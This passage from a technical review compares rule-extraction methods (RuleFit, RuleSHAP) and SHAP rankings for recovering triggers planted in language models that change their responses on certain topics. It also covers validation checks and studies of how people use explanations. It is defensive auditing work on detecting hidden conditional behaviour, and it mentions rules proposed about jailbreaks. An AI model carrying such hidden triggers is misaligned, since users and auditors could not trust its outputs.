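In Sovrano's study, single decision trees produced 648 to 1,058 rules per language model, and a variant of RuleFit produced up to 4,090. These totals cover 14 trigger-output pairs, so each pair still averages roughly 50 to 290 rules.

Part of the problem is that the LASSO penalty is the same for equivalent versions of a rule. The first split of a tree produces both "commonality at most 0.5" and "commonality above 0.5". A coefficient of 1 on the first, −1 on the second, or 0.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second gives the same predictions once the constant is adjusted, with the same penalty. If the regression splits the effect, the list has two rules instead of one, each with half the importance.

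Rules can also mislead when read one at a time. Friedman and Popescu warn that a rule with several features does not prove that those features interact, because other rules may cancel the interaction. For example, one rule might add 1 when commonality is low and positivity is high, and another might add 1 when commonality is low and positivity is low. Together they add 1 whenever commonality is low, regardless of positivity.

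Irrelevant conditions are another source of clutter. RuleFit takes rules only from the beginnings of each path, so if a tree splits on controversy before commonality and positivity, the rule for that pair also includes a condition on controversy. Spadaccini and colleagues instead use every combination of the conditions on a path. For three conditions, this gives seven candidate rules rather than three, including the correct one, which uses only commonality and positivity.

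### Disconnected conditions

The planted readability rule fires when interdisciplinarity is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0, which correspond to scores of 1, 3 and 5 on the original five-point scale. A tree path can't express this in one rule. Each new split on a feature narrows the interval that the path already allows, so the path always ends with a single interval per feature. Describing where the instruction applies takes three rules:

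- IF interdisciplinarity ≤ 0.3 THEN convoluted
- IF interdisciplinarity > 0.5 AND interdisciplinarity ≤ 0.7 THEN convoluted
- IF interdisciplinarity > 0.9 THEN convoluted

A tree also has trouble finding them. If the five levels are equally common, the best first split removes only a sixth of the squared error, whereas the right split for an ordinary threshold rule would remove all of it. A noisy feature can easily look like a better first split. The tree needs four splits on interdisciplinarity to recover the whole pattern, and it may reach its depth limit before then.

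RuleFit can also make the right predictions with a different list. It can start from a constant of 1, with one rule that subtracts 1 at a score of 2 and another that subtracts 1 at a score of 4. These two rules have a total coefficient size of 2, compared with 3 for the list above, so the LASSO selects them instead. The output then lists exceptions and contains none of the three planted intervals.

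## Using SHAP scores to guide rule extraction

RuleFit must identify the relevant features while it builds its trees, and one split on an irrelevant feature can add a useless condition to every rule below it. A global SHAP summary gives a rough estimate of which features are relevant before any tree is built. Sovrano's RuleSHAP combines the two methods, using SHAP scores to choose the features for the trees and then to choose among the resulting rules.

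### From scores to rules in four steps

The first step calculates each feature's upper-bound score and divides it by the total over all features to give a weight. The weights depend on the same nearest-topic lookup and near-minimum reference row as the SHAP rankings, so any errors in those rankings carry over to the weights.

In the second step, RuleSHAP grows 300 boosted trees, each up to five levels deep. It uses the XGBoost package, which can restrict each level of a tree to a random sample of features and make some features more likely to be chosen than others. RuleSHAP samples one feature per level, with a probability equal to the feature's weight. XGBoost then tries every threshold on that feature.

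Suppose commonality has a weight of 0.25, positivity has 0.35, and the other nine features share the remaining 0.40. A tree normally produces the rule "commonality ≤ 0.5 AND positivity > 0.5" without extra conditions only if it uses these two features on its first two levels. The chance of this, in either order, is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.35 = 17.5\%$, or about 52 of the 300 trees. If all eleven features had equal weights, the chance would be 2/121, or about 5 trees.

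The third step is a LASSO regression with a different penalty for each rule:

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Xw\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \epsilon}.$$

Here $v$ holds the model's outputs, and $X$ has a 1 wherever a rule fires and a 0 elsewhere. $\rho_j$ is the average weight of the features in rule $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rules that use high-scoring features therefore get a smaller penalty. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the penalties under the weights above compare as follows.

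| Features in the rule | Average weight | Penalty multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Commonality and positivity | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Commonality, positivity and controversy | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| Controversy | 0.04 | 22.5 |

To be kept, a rule on controversy alone has to improve the fit far more than the planted rule needs to. The penalty is less effective at removing an irrelevant condition from an otherwise correct rule, since adding controversy raises the multiplier by only 40%. The penalty is smallest for a rule on positivity alone, which omits half of the planted predicate.

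The last step ranks the surviving rules by $|w|$. RuleFit also multiplies $|w|$ by a factor that depends on the firing rate. Sovrano dropped this factor because a planted rule may affect only a few inputs.

The earlier steps still disadvantage rare rules. A trigger with effect $a$ that does not fire on the reference row has an upper-bound score of $1.00a$ if it fires on half of the rows, but only $0.11a$ if it fires on 1% of them. The rare trigger's feature gets about a ninth of the weight, so fewer trees use it and the penalty on its rules is about nine times as large.

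### When the guidance can mislead

Sovrano proves that the weighting helps under certain conditions. For the trees, if the relevant features have total weight $q$, a path with $L$ splits includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-q)^L$. This probability is higher than with equal weights whenever $q$ exceeds the relevant features' share of all the features, which is 2/11, or 0.18, for a two-feature rule. If the two features' combined SHAP weight is below that, weighted sampling does worse than sampling with equal weights.

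Meeting this condition is not enough to extract a conjunction. With 300 trees, even equal weights would almost certainly put a relevant feature on some path. Extracting the planted rule requires both features near the top of the same tree, and the chance of that depends on the product of their weights. If one had a weight of 0.60 and the other 0.01, $q$ would be well above 0.18, but the chance of the right pair would be 1.2%, below the 1.7% under equal weights. The near-minimum reference row makes such an imbalance more likely, since it favours positivity over commonality.

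The proof for the regression treats the SHAP weights as preliminary estimates of which rules are relevant. It assumes that the penalties on irrelevant rules grow increasingly heavy relative to those on relevant rules as the data grow. But the penalty depends only on which features a rule uses. "Commonality ≤ 0.7 AND positivity > 0.5" gets the same penalty as the planted rule, so the weighting cannot help find the right threshold. Sovrano acknowledges that the justification fails if the SHAP scores are uninformative or misleading, and that the method therefore needs empirical tests.

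### Results on the planted triggers

Averaged over the five language models, MRR@1 was 0 for single decision trees, 0.314 for RuleFit and 0.571 for RuleSHAP. The trees probably failed because their paths keep splitting after the planted conditions, which leaves extra conditions in every rule. The next table shows the averages by trigger type, along with those for the SHAP feature ranking.

| Method | Single-feature | Conjunctive (two-feature) | Disconnected (three-feature) |
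|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| SHAP feature ranking | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit is largest for conjunctions, where a method has to find two features together. One of its clearest successes was on GPT-4o with the three-feature trigger. The top rule for explanation length was "commonality ≤ 0.5 AND positivity > 0.5", with a coefficient of 2,006, or about 2,000 extra characters. The next rule had a coefficient of 111.

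That success counts towards the disconnected column, although the rule is an ordinary conjunction. The three-feature trigger includes everything in the two-feature one, so several of its six trigger-output pairs don't test the disconnected condition. Among the directly measured outputs, only readability tests it. No single tree path can express the three separate intervals, and Sovrano's matching criteria don't define what counts as correct in that case. RuleSHAP still got credit for the readability pair on GPT-4o, so the evaluation probably accepted one of the intervals.

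RuleFit did better than RuleSHAP in two cases, each time by a single pair. On GPT-3.5 turbo, RuleFit ranked the right rule first for two of the three single-feature pairs, and RuleSHAP did so for one. The SHAP-based penalty caused this loss, because RuleSHAP without the penalty also succeeded on two. On the disconnected trigger with Llama-3.1 8B, RuleFit succeeded on two of six pairs and RuleSHAP on one.

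The overall difference is harder to attribute to chance. A signed-rank test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.003 for MRR@1, though the test assumes the pairs are independent, and many share topics and triggers. The comparison also leaves out newer rule extractors such as FIRE. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes FIRE, which replaces the LASSO with a different kind of optimisation to select rules faster and predict more accurately.

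### Why the ranking and the rules have different scales

The table's conjunction scores for SHAP (0.40) and RuleFit (0.32) measure different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that SHAP detects conjunctions better. SHAP succeeds when a planted feature ranks first among 11. A rule extractor has to return the right features, thresholds and directions for the right output.

A planted feature is much easier to find by chance than the planted rule. If either planted feature counts, a random ranking has a 2/11 chance of putting one first. With five rating levels, each feature allows four thresholds and two directions, so a random rule with one condition on each of two features has a 1 in $55 \times 8 \times 8 = 3{,}520$ chance of matching the planted rule. The SHAP scores also seem to cover 12 pairs per model, whereas the rule scores cover 14.

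Scoring the rules as feature rankings would make them comparable with SHAP's rankings. A rule that matches exactly must contain the planted features, so RuleSHAP's top rule contains them in at least 72% of the conjunctive pairs, while SHAP ranks a planted feature first in only 40%. On this measure, RuleSHAP's rules identify the planted features better than the SHAP ranking used to guide their extraction.

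### Which step produces the gain

Sovrano also tested RuleSHAP without the weighted sampling, without the weighted penalty, and without either. MRR@1 is the fraction of pairs with the right rule in first place, so multiplying it by the total number of pairs gives the number of such pairs.

| Method | Single-feature (of 15) | Conjunctive (of 25) | Disconnected (of 30) | All (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
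| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| RuleFit with unweighted XGBoost | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| RuleSHAP, weighted penalty only | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| RuleSHAP, weighted sampling only | 10 | 13 | 10 | 33 |
| RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 |

The average MRR@1 is about 0.18 without either step and about 0.47 with sampling alone. Adding the penalty to sampling raises it to 0.57, but the penalty alone gives no improvement. This makes sense because a lighter penalty can help a rule only if the trees have already produced it.

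The Shapley formula can divide the credit here too, by averaging each component's gain over the two orders. Sampling gains 20 pairs when added first and 27 when added second, so its share is 23.5. The penalty gains 0 when added first and 7 when added second, so its share is 3.5.

These shares exaggerate how much sampling improves on ordinary RuleFit. Sovrano describes the unweighted XGBoost version as RuleSHAP with uniform weights, which implies that it also gets one random feature per level. Most of its splits would then use irrelevant features, which may be why it does worse than RuleFit. Sampling adds 11 pairs to RuleFit's 22, and the penalty adds 7 more. Testing an XGBoost version with every feature available at every split would show how much of the gain requires SHAP.

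A later study by Sovrano and colleagues is consistent with sampling being the more useful step. They used RuleSHAP to propose rules about arithmetic and jailbreaks, and switched off the LASSO to keep more candidates. They then joined rules with OR as long as each addition improved the fit. The combined rules can also describe disconnected conditions.

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit also depends on the kind of output. Six pairs per model use direct measurements of the text, and the other eight use ratings by a language model. On the direct measurements, RuleSHAP put the right rule first for 22 of 30 pairs, compared with 17 for RuleFit. On the ratings, it did so for 18 of 40, compared with 5 for RuleFit. So 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 extra successes come from the ratings, which are less dependable and which Sovrano treats as supplementary evidence. RuleSHAP improves MRR@1 by 29% on the direct measurements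 alone, compared with 82% overall.

### Exact rules and the rows they select

RuleSHAP and RuleFit have similar Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC). The median MCC was 0.76 for RuleSHAP's top rule and 0.75 for RuleFit's, and 0.80 and 0.78 for their top three rules together. RuleFit's top rule therefore selects topics almost as accurately as RuleSHAP's, even though its conditions match the planted ones much less often.

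Both results can be true because most failures were near misses. Sovrano found that most had the right output or direction but at least one wrong condition or threshold. In the earlier example with evenly spread ratings, a threshold one level off gave an MCC of 0.75 or 0.78. RuleSHAP's main benefit is therefore that it states the rule more exactly. This matters more to someone who wants to know what instruction a model received than to someone who only needs to find the affected topics.

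RuleSHAP also leaves many rules to read. It returned between 943 and 2,316 per language model, or roughly 67 to 165 per pair. Its total was 12.4% lower than RuleFit's.

When the method found the right rule, that rule was usually near the top. A correct rule came first for 40 pairs and, judging by the scores, between second and tenth for about ten more. The remaining 20 or so pairs had no correct rule in the top ten.

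### Recovering a feature that SHAP ranked low

For the single-feature trigger, commonality seems to have ranked only seventh on Llama-3.1 8B and fourth on Llama-3.1 70B. Yet RuleSHAP ranked the correct commonality rule first for two of the three outputs on each model.

This is possible because a low weight makes XGBoost use a feature less often without excluding it. If commonality had a weight of 0.04, about 12 of the 300 trees would still start with it. XGBoost would try every threshold in each of those trees, so the planted threshold would probably be among the candidates. Only a weight of 0 excludes a feature, as XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* confirms with a small test.

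The regression then evaluates the candidates by how well they fit the real topics and their measured outputs, without using the artificial inputs that may have distorted the SHAP values. A strong rule can therefore stay in the model despite a heavier penalty, and the fit partly corrects errors in the ranking.

On Llama-3.1 70B, the unweighted version found none of the three rules and sampling alone found two, so a feature ranked fourth may still have had an above-average weight. On Llama-3.1 8B, both versions found one rule, and the second appeared only with the penalty. However, the inferred SHAP ranks probably concern length alone. SHAP may have ranked commonality higher for the other two outputs, which would make it less surprising that these rules were found.

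### SHAP guidance in other rule learners

A simpler measure might guide rule extraction as well as SHAP does. Das (2026), in *Differential Proteomics to Symbolic Rules*, tested this with a rule learner that distinguishes lung tumours from adjacent normal tissue by protein levels. The learner fits a linear model to 100 proteins, then considers only the 14 with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. Choosing proteins by the size of their coefficients instead gave the same 14 proteins, rules and predictions.

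Removing SHAP altogether raised the F1 score from 0.960 to 0.991 across all 111 patients. Among the 102 patients with both types of tissue, it lowered the score from 0.980 to 0.975. Das also included a "high SHAP" condition in the rules, but the linear models used so few proteins that the cutoff was 0 and every protein passed.

This is weak evidence against SHAP guidance in general. In a linear model, SHAP values are coefficients multiplied by distances from the mean, so the two rankings should be similar. The data were also easy to classify, since the laboratory channel used to measure a sample predicted the tissue type with an F1 of 0.991. But Sovrano's study lacks a comparison with a guide that takes less computation, such as weights based on distance correlation.

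SHAP values can also help a user choose which rules to inspect after extraction. In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko extracted 9,939 rules from a random forest that classifies the movements of fishing vessels. They display the rules' value ranges next to the average SHAP values for each type of movement.

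The rules and the SHAP scores sometimes disagreed. Distance from port appeared in many of the rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP value there. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that this feature helps narrow down the candidates, perhaps by filtering out vessels near a port, but isn't central to the classification. Low curvature of the path was common in the rules for both forward movement and entering or leaving port, but its SHAP values showed a large effect only on forward movement. The number of rules that mention a feature is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

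### The other RuleSHAP

Spadaccini and colleagues use the name RuleSHAP for a different method, which first builds a model from rules and then calculates that model's SHAP values. Their aim is to discover how features relate to a health outcome and to show how certain each effect is.

The method fits a linear model and grows a random forest on its residuals, so the rules taken from the forest mostly describe nonlinear effects and interactions. A Bayesian regression then estimates coefficients for the linear terms and rules together, shrinking weak effects towards zero. It sets the overall strength of shrinkage separately for linear terms and rules, because thousands of useless rules could otherwise make it shrink real linear effects too much.

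The regression produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients instead of one. Each set gives different SHAP values, and the middle 95% of the values for a given person and feature form a credible interval. If the interval excludes 0, that local effect counts as significant. This test wouldn't work with RuleFit's own importance scores because they are never negative, so an interval around them would exclude 0 even for pure noise.

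Spadaccini and colleagues also show that testing features on the same data used to select them can produce too many false positives. In 100 simulated datasets, they selected the eight features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and tested them with a linear regression. Of the 309 noise features selected, 68 tested as significant, a rate of 22% instead of the intended 5%. Sovrano's RuleSHAP also uses the same data for the SHAP scores, the trees and the regression, so a large coefficient from it does not establish statistical significance.

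The main simulations used a standard test function with five relevant features. Of these, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $x_3$ has a U-shaped effect, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ have linear effects, with that of $x_4$ twice as strong. The data also included irrelevant features, and random noise made up about 80% of the variance in the outcome. In small samples, the method was better than random forests and HorseRule, RuleFit's Bayesian successor, at identifying noise and linear effects. It was about as good on the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it missed $x_3$. A U-shaped effect has no overall slope, so only rules can represent it, and the rules from small samples were not stable enough. In larger samples, the method's estimates were at least as good as the others', including for $x_3$.

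A second experiment compared the new method's credible intervals with those from HorseRule and from BART, a Bayesian model made of many small trees. It used 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes, from 500 to 3,000 rows. The new method had the fewest significant SHAP values for noise features and the most for features with real effects.

Spadaccini and colleagues added four columns of random noise to data from a Dutch health study as a check, and none had a significant effect. In the model, age affected cholesterol differently in women and men, with the largest difference above age 52. This fits earlier evidence that women's cholesterol rises after menopause.

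The method is less suited to finding planted triggers. Every leaf of its trees must contain at least 2.5% of the rows, so it can't isolate a rule that fires on 1% of them. It is also slow. On a computing cluster, one fit took about 40 minutes with 300 rows, six hours with 1,000 and almost five days with 5,000. Spadaccini and colleagues expect most uses to need fewer samples of the coefficients, but at the speed they recorded, fitting all 14 trigger-output pairs for a language model with 5,000 topics would take nearly ten weeks of computing.

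## Validating a rule and choosing what to report

Outside an experiment, an analyst has no known correct rule to compare an extracted rule with. They can still check whether the rule holds on new data, how strongly it correlates with the output, and whether extraction finds it again on other samples. They can also change only whether an input meets the rule's conditions, then run the model again.

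### Checks that use existing data

The analyst should set some rows aside before calculating any SHAP scores, because methods such as RuleSHAP use the same data at every step. The rule's effect on these held-out rows is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta = \bar f_{\text{rule fires}} - \bar f_{\text{rule does not fire}}.$$

Rare rules need a large held-out set. If a rule fires on 1% of 2,000 rows, the first average comes from only about 20 rows. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.35 across those rows, the 95% interval for $\Delta$ is about ±0.15.

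It also helps to look at rows that fail exactly one condition. If topics that fail only the controversy condition get explanations as long as those for topics that meet every condition, the controversy condition probably does nothing.

For the correlation check, Sovrano uses "correlation certificates", significance tests of the distance correlation between one feature and one output. He treats rules with weak certificates as unreliable. But with this much data, even weak correlations can be significant. Across the 10,544 topics for Llama-3.1 8B, an ordinary correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.002. On one of the five models, interdisciplinarity had a significant distance correlation with readability under the planted readability rule, though it was only 0.06. A certificate also covers only one feature at a time, so it can't confirm a rule that joins features with AND. Correlating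 the output with a column that records whether the whole rule fires would test the rule more directly.

To check stability, the analyst can repeat the extraction on resampled data and count how often the same rule, or one that selects nearly the same rows, reappears. This count can overstate a rule's stability. If two features select identical rows and the software breaks ties by column order, it will pick the same feature every time.

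Errors in the features can also change whether a rule applies to a topic. When Sovrano had 80 topics rated again with reworded prompts, 87.5% of the ratings matched exactly and 99.8% were within one point. That is good for a single rating, but a rule with four conditions depends on four ratings. If each changes independently an eighth of the time, at least one changes for about 41% of topics, although a change only affects the result when the rating crosses the rule's threshold.

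### Changing one condition at a time

A rule can pass all of these checks and still contain the wrong condition. The example model writes a long explanation (output 1) when commonality is at most 0.4 and positivity is at least 0.6. Suppose all 25 combinations of the two ratings are equally common, and negativity always equals 1.2 minus positivity. The table shows four rules an extractor might return. For the last two columns, the analyst takes the topics where the rule fires, moves one rating to the nearest level that breaks its condition, and keeps everything else fixed.

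| Extracted rule | Held-out difference | Change after breaking the commonality condition | Change after breaking the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 AND positivity ≥ 0.6 | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 AND negativity ≤ 0.6 | 1.00 | −1 | 0 |
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 AND positivity ≥ 0.8 | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.60 | none to break |

The negativity rule selects exactly the right topics, so only the altered inputs expose it.

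A change of 0 doesn't always mean that the feature is wrong. In the third rule, the threshold is one level too strict, and lowering positivity further, to 0.4, shortens the explanation. No level of negativity shortens it. In the last rule, the average change is −0.60 because 60% of topics change completely and the rest don't change at all, which suggests that the rule is missing a condition.

An extracted rule therefore describes an association until someone runs such a test. The extractor uses data on which feature values and outputs occur together, and several different functions can produce the same pattern. Like interventional SHAP, the test can require unrealistic inputs, such as a topic that is both very positive and very negative.

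Language models are harder to test, because an analyst can only measure a topic's ratings, not set them. One option is to word the same request in two ways, such as "Explain aspirin" and "Explain acetylsalicylic acid". The second name is less familiar, but it also sounds more technical, so the analyst would have to rate both wordings and keep only pairs that differ mainly in commonality.

### Rules from models with no planted trigger

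Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the language models' ordinary responses, with no trigger planted. Some patterns were unsurprising, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini writing more positively about positive topics. Others differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B wrote harder-to-read prose about controversial topics, while GPT-3.5 turbo did so about technical, interdisciplinary or conceptually dense topics.

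For Llama-3.1 8B, Sovrano extracted rules from five random training samples and checked each sample's rules on the topics left out of it. He measured direction consistency, the share of held-out cases in which a rule's effect has the same sign as in training. It was 1.00 for length and 0.96 each for readability, sentiment and subjectivity, averaging 0.97. Sovrano defines the measure as a fraction of topics, but a single topic has no effect to compare. The figures would fit 25 checks per output (the top five rules from each of five samples), with at most one failure per output.

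A rule that fitted pure noise would get the sign right only half the time, so 0.97 is good evidence that the patterns are real. But all four rules in the table above would score 1.00, and even very weak effects can score highly. If a rule fires on half of 2,000 held-out topics and shifts the output by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sign will be right about 99% of the time. The score also doesn't show that different training samples produced the same rules, because each sample's own rules were scored.

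Sovrano then used some of the rules to decide when to intervene. One rule selected topics with conceptual density of at least 0.8, commonality of at most 0.4, negativity of 1.0 and neutrality of at most 0.6. It matched 173 topics, about 1.6% of the model's full set. He added an instruction, for these topics only, to write objectively and avoid opinions and emotive language. The mean subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15, a drop of 0.86 standard deviations of the paired differences.

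Three other rules gave similar results. On 55 topics, subjectivity fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On two sets of topics, one of 225 and one of 300, an instruction to write simply lowered the readability index from between 19 and 20 to below 15 (higher means harder to read).

These results show that a rule can select cases before the model writes anything, since it needs only the topic's ratings. This is useful because the instructions can also change length or readability, and the rule leaves the other 98% of responses unchanged.

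They are weaker evidence that the rule selects well, because the scores cover only topics where a rule fires, and an instruction to be objective should lower subjectivity almost anywhere. If the average topic also scored about 0.50 beforehand, the topics the rule selected would not be unusual. Giving the same instruction to 173 randomly chosen topics would show whether they are.

The experiment provides even less evidence about cause, because it varied the instruction but not density, commonality or negativity. For instance, many of the selected topics might be diseases, and the model might write subjectively about diseases for some reason other than these three features. Sovrano therefore describes extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that still need targeted tests.

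### Whether people do better with rules or importance scores

A correct rule is useful only if people can apply it. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this with 340 people recruited online. Participants saw a global explanation of a small neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The explanation was a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a random mix of the two across trials. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. In 40 trials, participants predicted the network's answer, and in another 40 they tried to change it by altering one attribute. Some trials hid the explanation, so participants had to rely on memory.

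| Task | Dataset | Success with rules | Success with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Weights worked better for wine, and rules worked better for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, but hiding the weights made no significant difference, so people seem to remember weights more easily.

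Unlike the bars in a SHAP bar chart, each of these weights has a sign, and a reader can multiply it by the attribute's value to work out a prediction. The wine results therefore favour simple linear explanations, but not necessarily global SHAP scores. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part, so the results may not hold for readers who find these displays confusing.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group got no explanation, and each of the others got feature importance scores, a single counterfactual (a similar house with a different prediction) or an interval counterfactual. An interval counterfactual resembles a rule because it gives a range of values for each feature.

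Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The regression coefficient for error was −0.16 for intervals (p < 0.05) and −0.10 for importance scores (p = 0.16). The gap between these coefficients is only about one standard error, and Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they call intervals superior. When participants had to predict the AI's price without seeing its prediction or an explanation, no group did better than the others.

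The interval group also let the AI decide more often, though only when all ten features were visible. This was sensible here because people generally made larger errors on their own.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each judge eight loan applications with no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four types of explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the six groups. The estimated odds of a correct decision were 40% higher with feature-based explanations (p = 0.035) and 48% higher with counterfactuals (p = 0.015), but neither met the study's threshold of p < 0.01. Rules didn't show even this much of an effect. The AI's stated confidence affected reliance more than the explanations did, with high confidence multiplying the odds that people would follow its prediction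 by 3.4.

Explanations can also persuade people without helping them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested 37 participants, including professional analysts, on fraud detection. With Shapley explanations, they did no better but became more confident. Rules carry a similar risk. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on AI predictions, including wrong ones.

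Asking people which explanation they like is a poor test of whether it helps them predict a system's decisions. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 people predicted the decisions of a simple system. Counterfactual explanations led to more correct predictions than no explanation, but no more than causal explanations, even though participants found the counterfactual ones more satisfying and trusted them more. The same caution applies to *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), in which participants rated a simplified display as easier to interpret than a model's raw rules.

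None of these experiments asked people to find a fault in a model. Okeson and colleagues did study developers looking for faults, but those developers compared several SHAP charts and had no rules. For debugging, the choice between SHAP summaries and rules still depends mainly on what each contains.

### Choosing an explanation

The following procedure is a reasonable starting point.

1. Decide what the reader will do with the explanation. If they need to know which inputs to collect, monitor or plot first, a ranking is enough. It should include the maximum as well as the mean, in case a feature matters only rarely. Deleting a feature requires the stricter check on shuffled data.
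2. Draw dependence plots for the top features. If the effects are gradual, give the ranking with a direction for each feature and skip the rules. If there are jumps, extract rules.
3. Use a rule when the reader needs to know when a behaviour occurs or which cases to handle differently. For selecting cases, a good held-out result is sufficient, whatever the cause.
4. Run the targeted test before saying that a condition produces the behaviour. Until then, write that topics of a certain kind tend to get a certain response.
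5. Give both when looking for unknown behaviour, or when a rule covers only part of what the model does. Agreement between them is weak confirmation if SHAP scores guided the extraction, and both can miss a rare trigger.

Reporting both a SHAP summary and a rule may also help, because each can prevent a misreading of the other. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing pairs of explanations for this purpose. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP charts but recommended adding normal ranges or thresholds, which is the kind of information a rule contains.

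Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation of their own case. The experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found global SHAP charts of a credit model hard for ordinary consumers to understand and unsuitable for exercising individual rights.

A ranking should come with the SHAP settings listed earlier, the summary used, and the range of ranks each feature took over repeated runs. The direction of each feature's effect is also worth reporting, because importance is a poor guide to it. In the synthetic test from *φ-Table*, the ranking by SHAP score agreed only moderately with the ranking by size of linear effect.

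A rule needs a different set of details:

- its firing rate, and the number of held-out rows on which it fires;
- the average output when it fires and when it doesn't, with an interval for the difference;
- its fidelity, and what happens to rows that no rule covers;
- the number of rules the extractor returned, and how often this one came back on other samples;
- the result of the targeted test, or a plain statement that nobody has run one.

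For the rule that selected 173 topics, this would mean adding the mean subjectivity of the remaining topics and the number of training samples that returned the rule. It would also mean stating that the study didn't vary the topics' properties one at a time.
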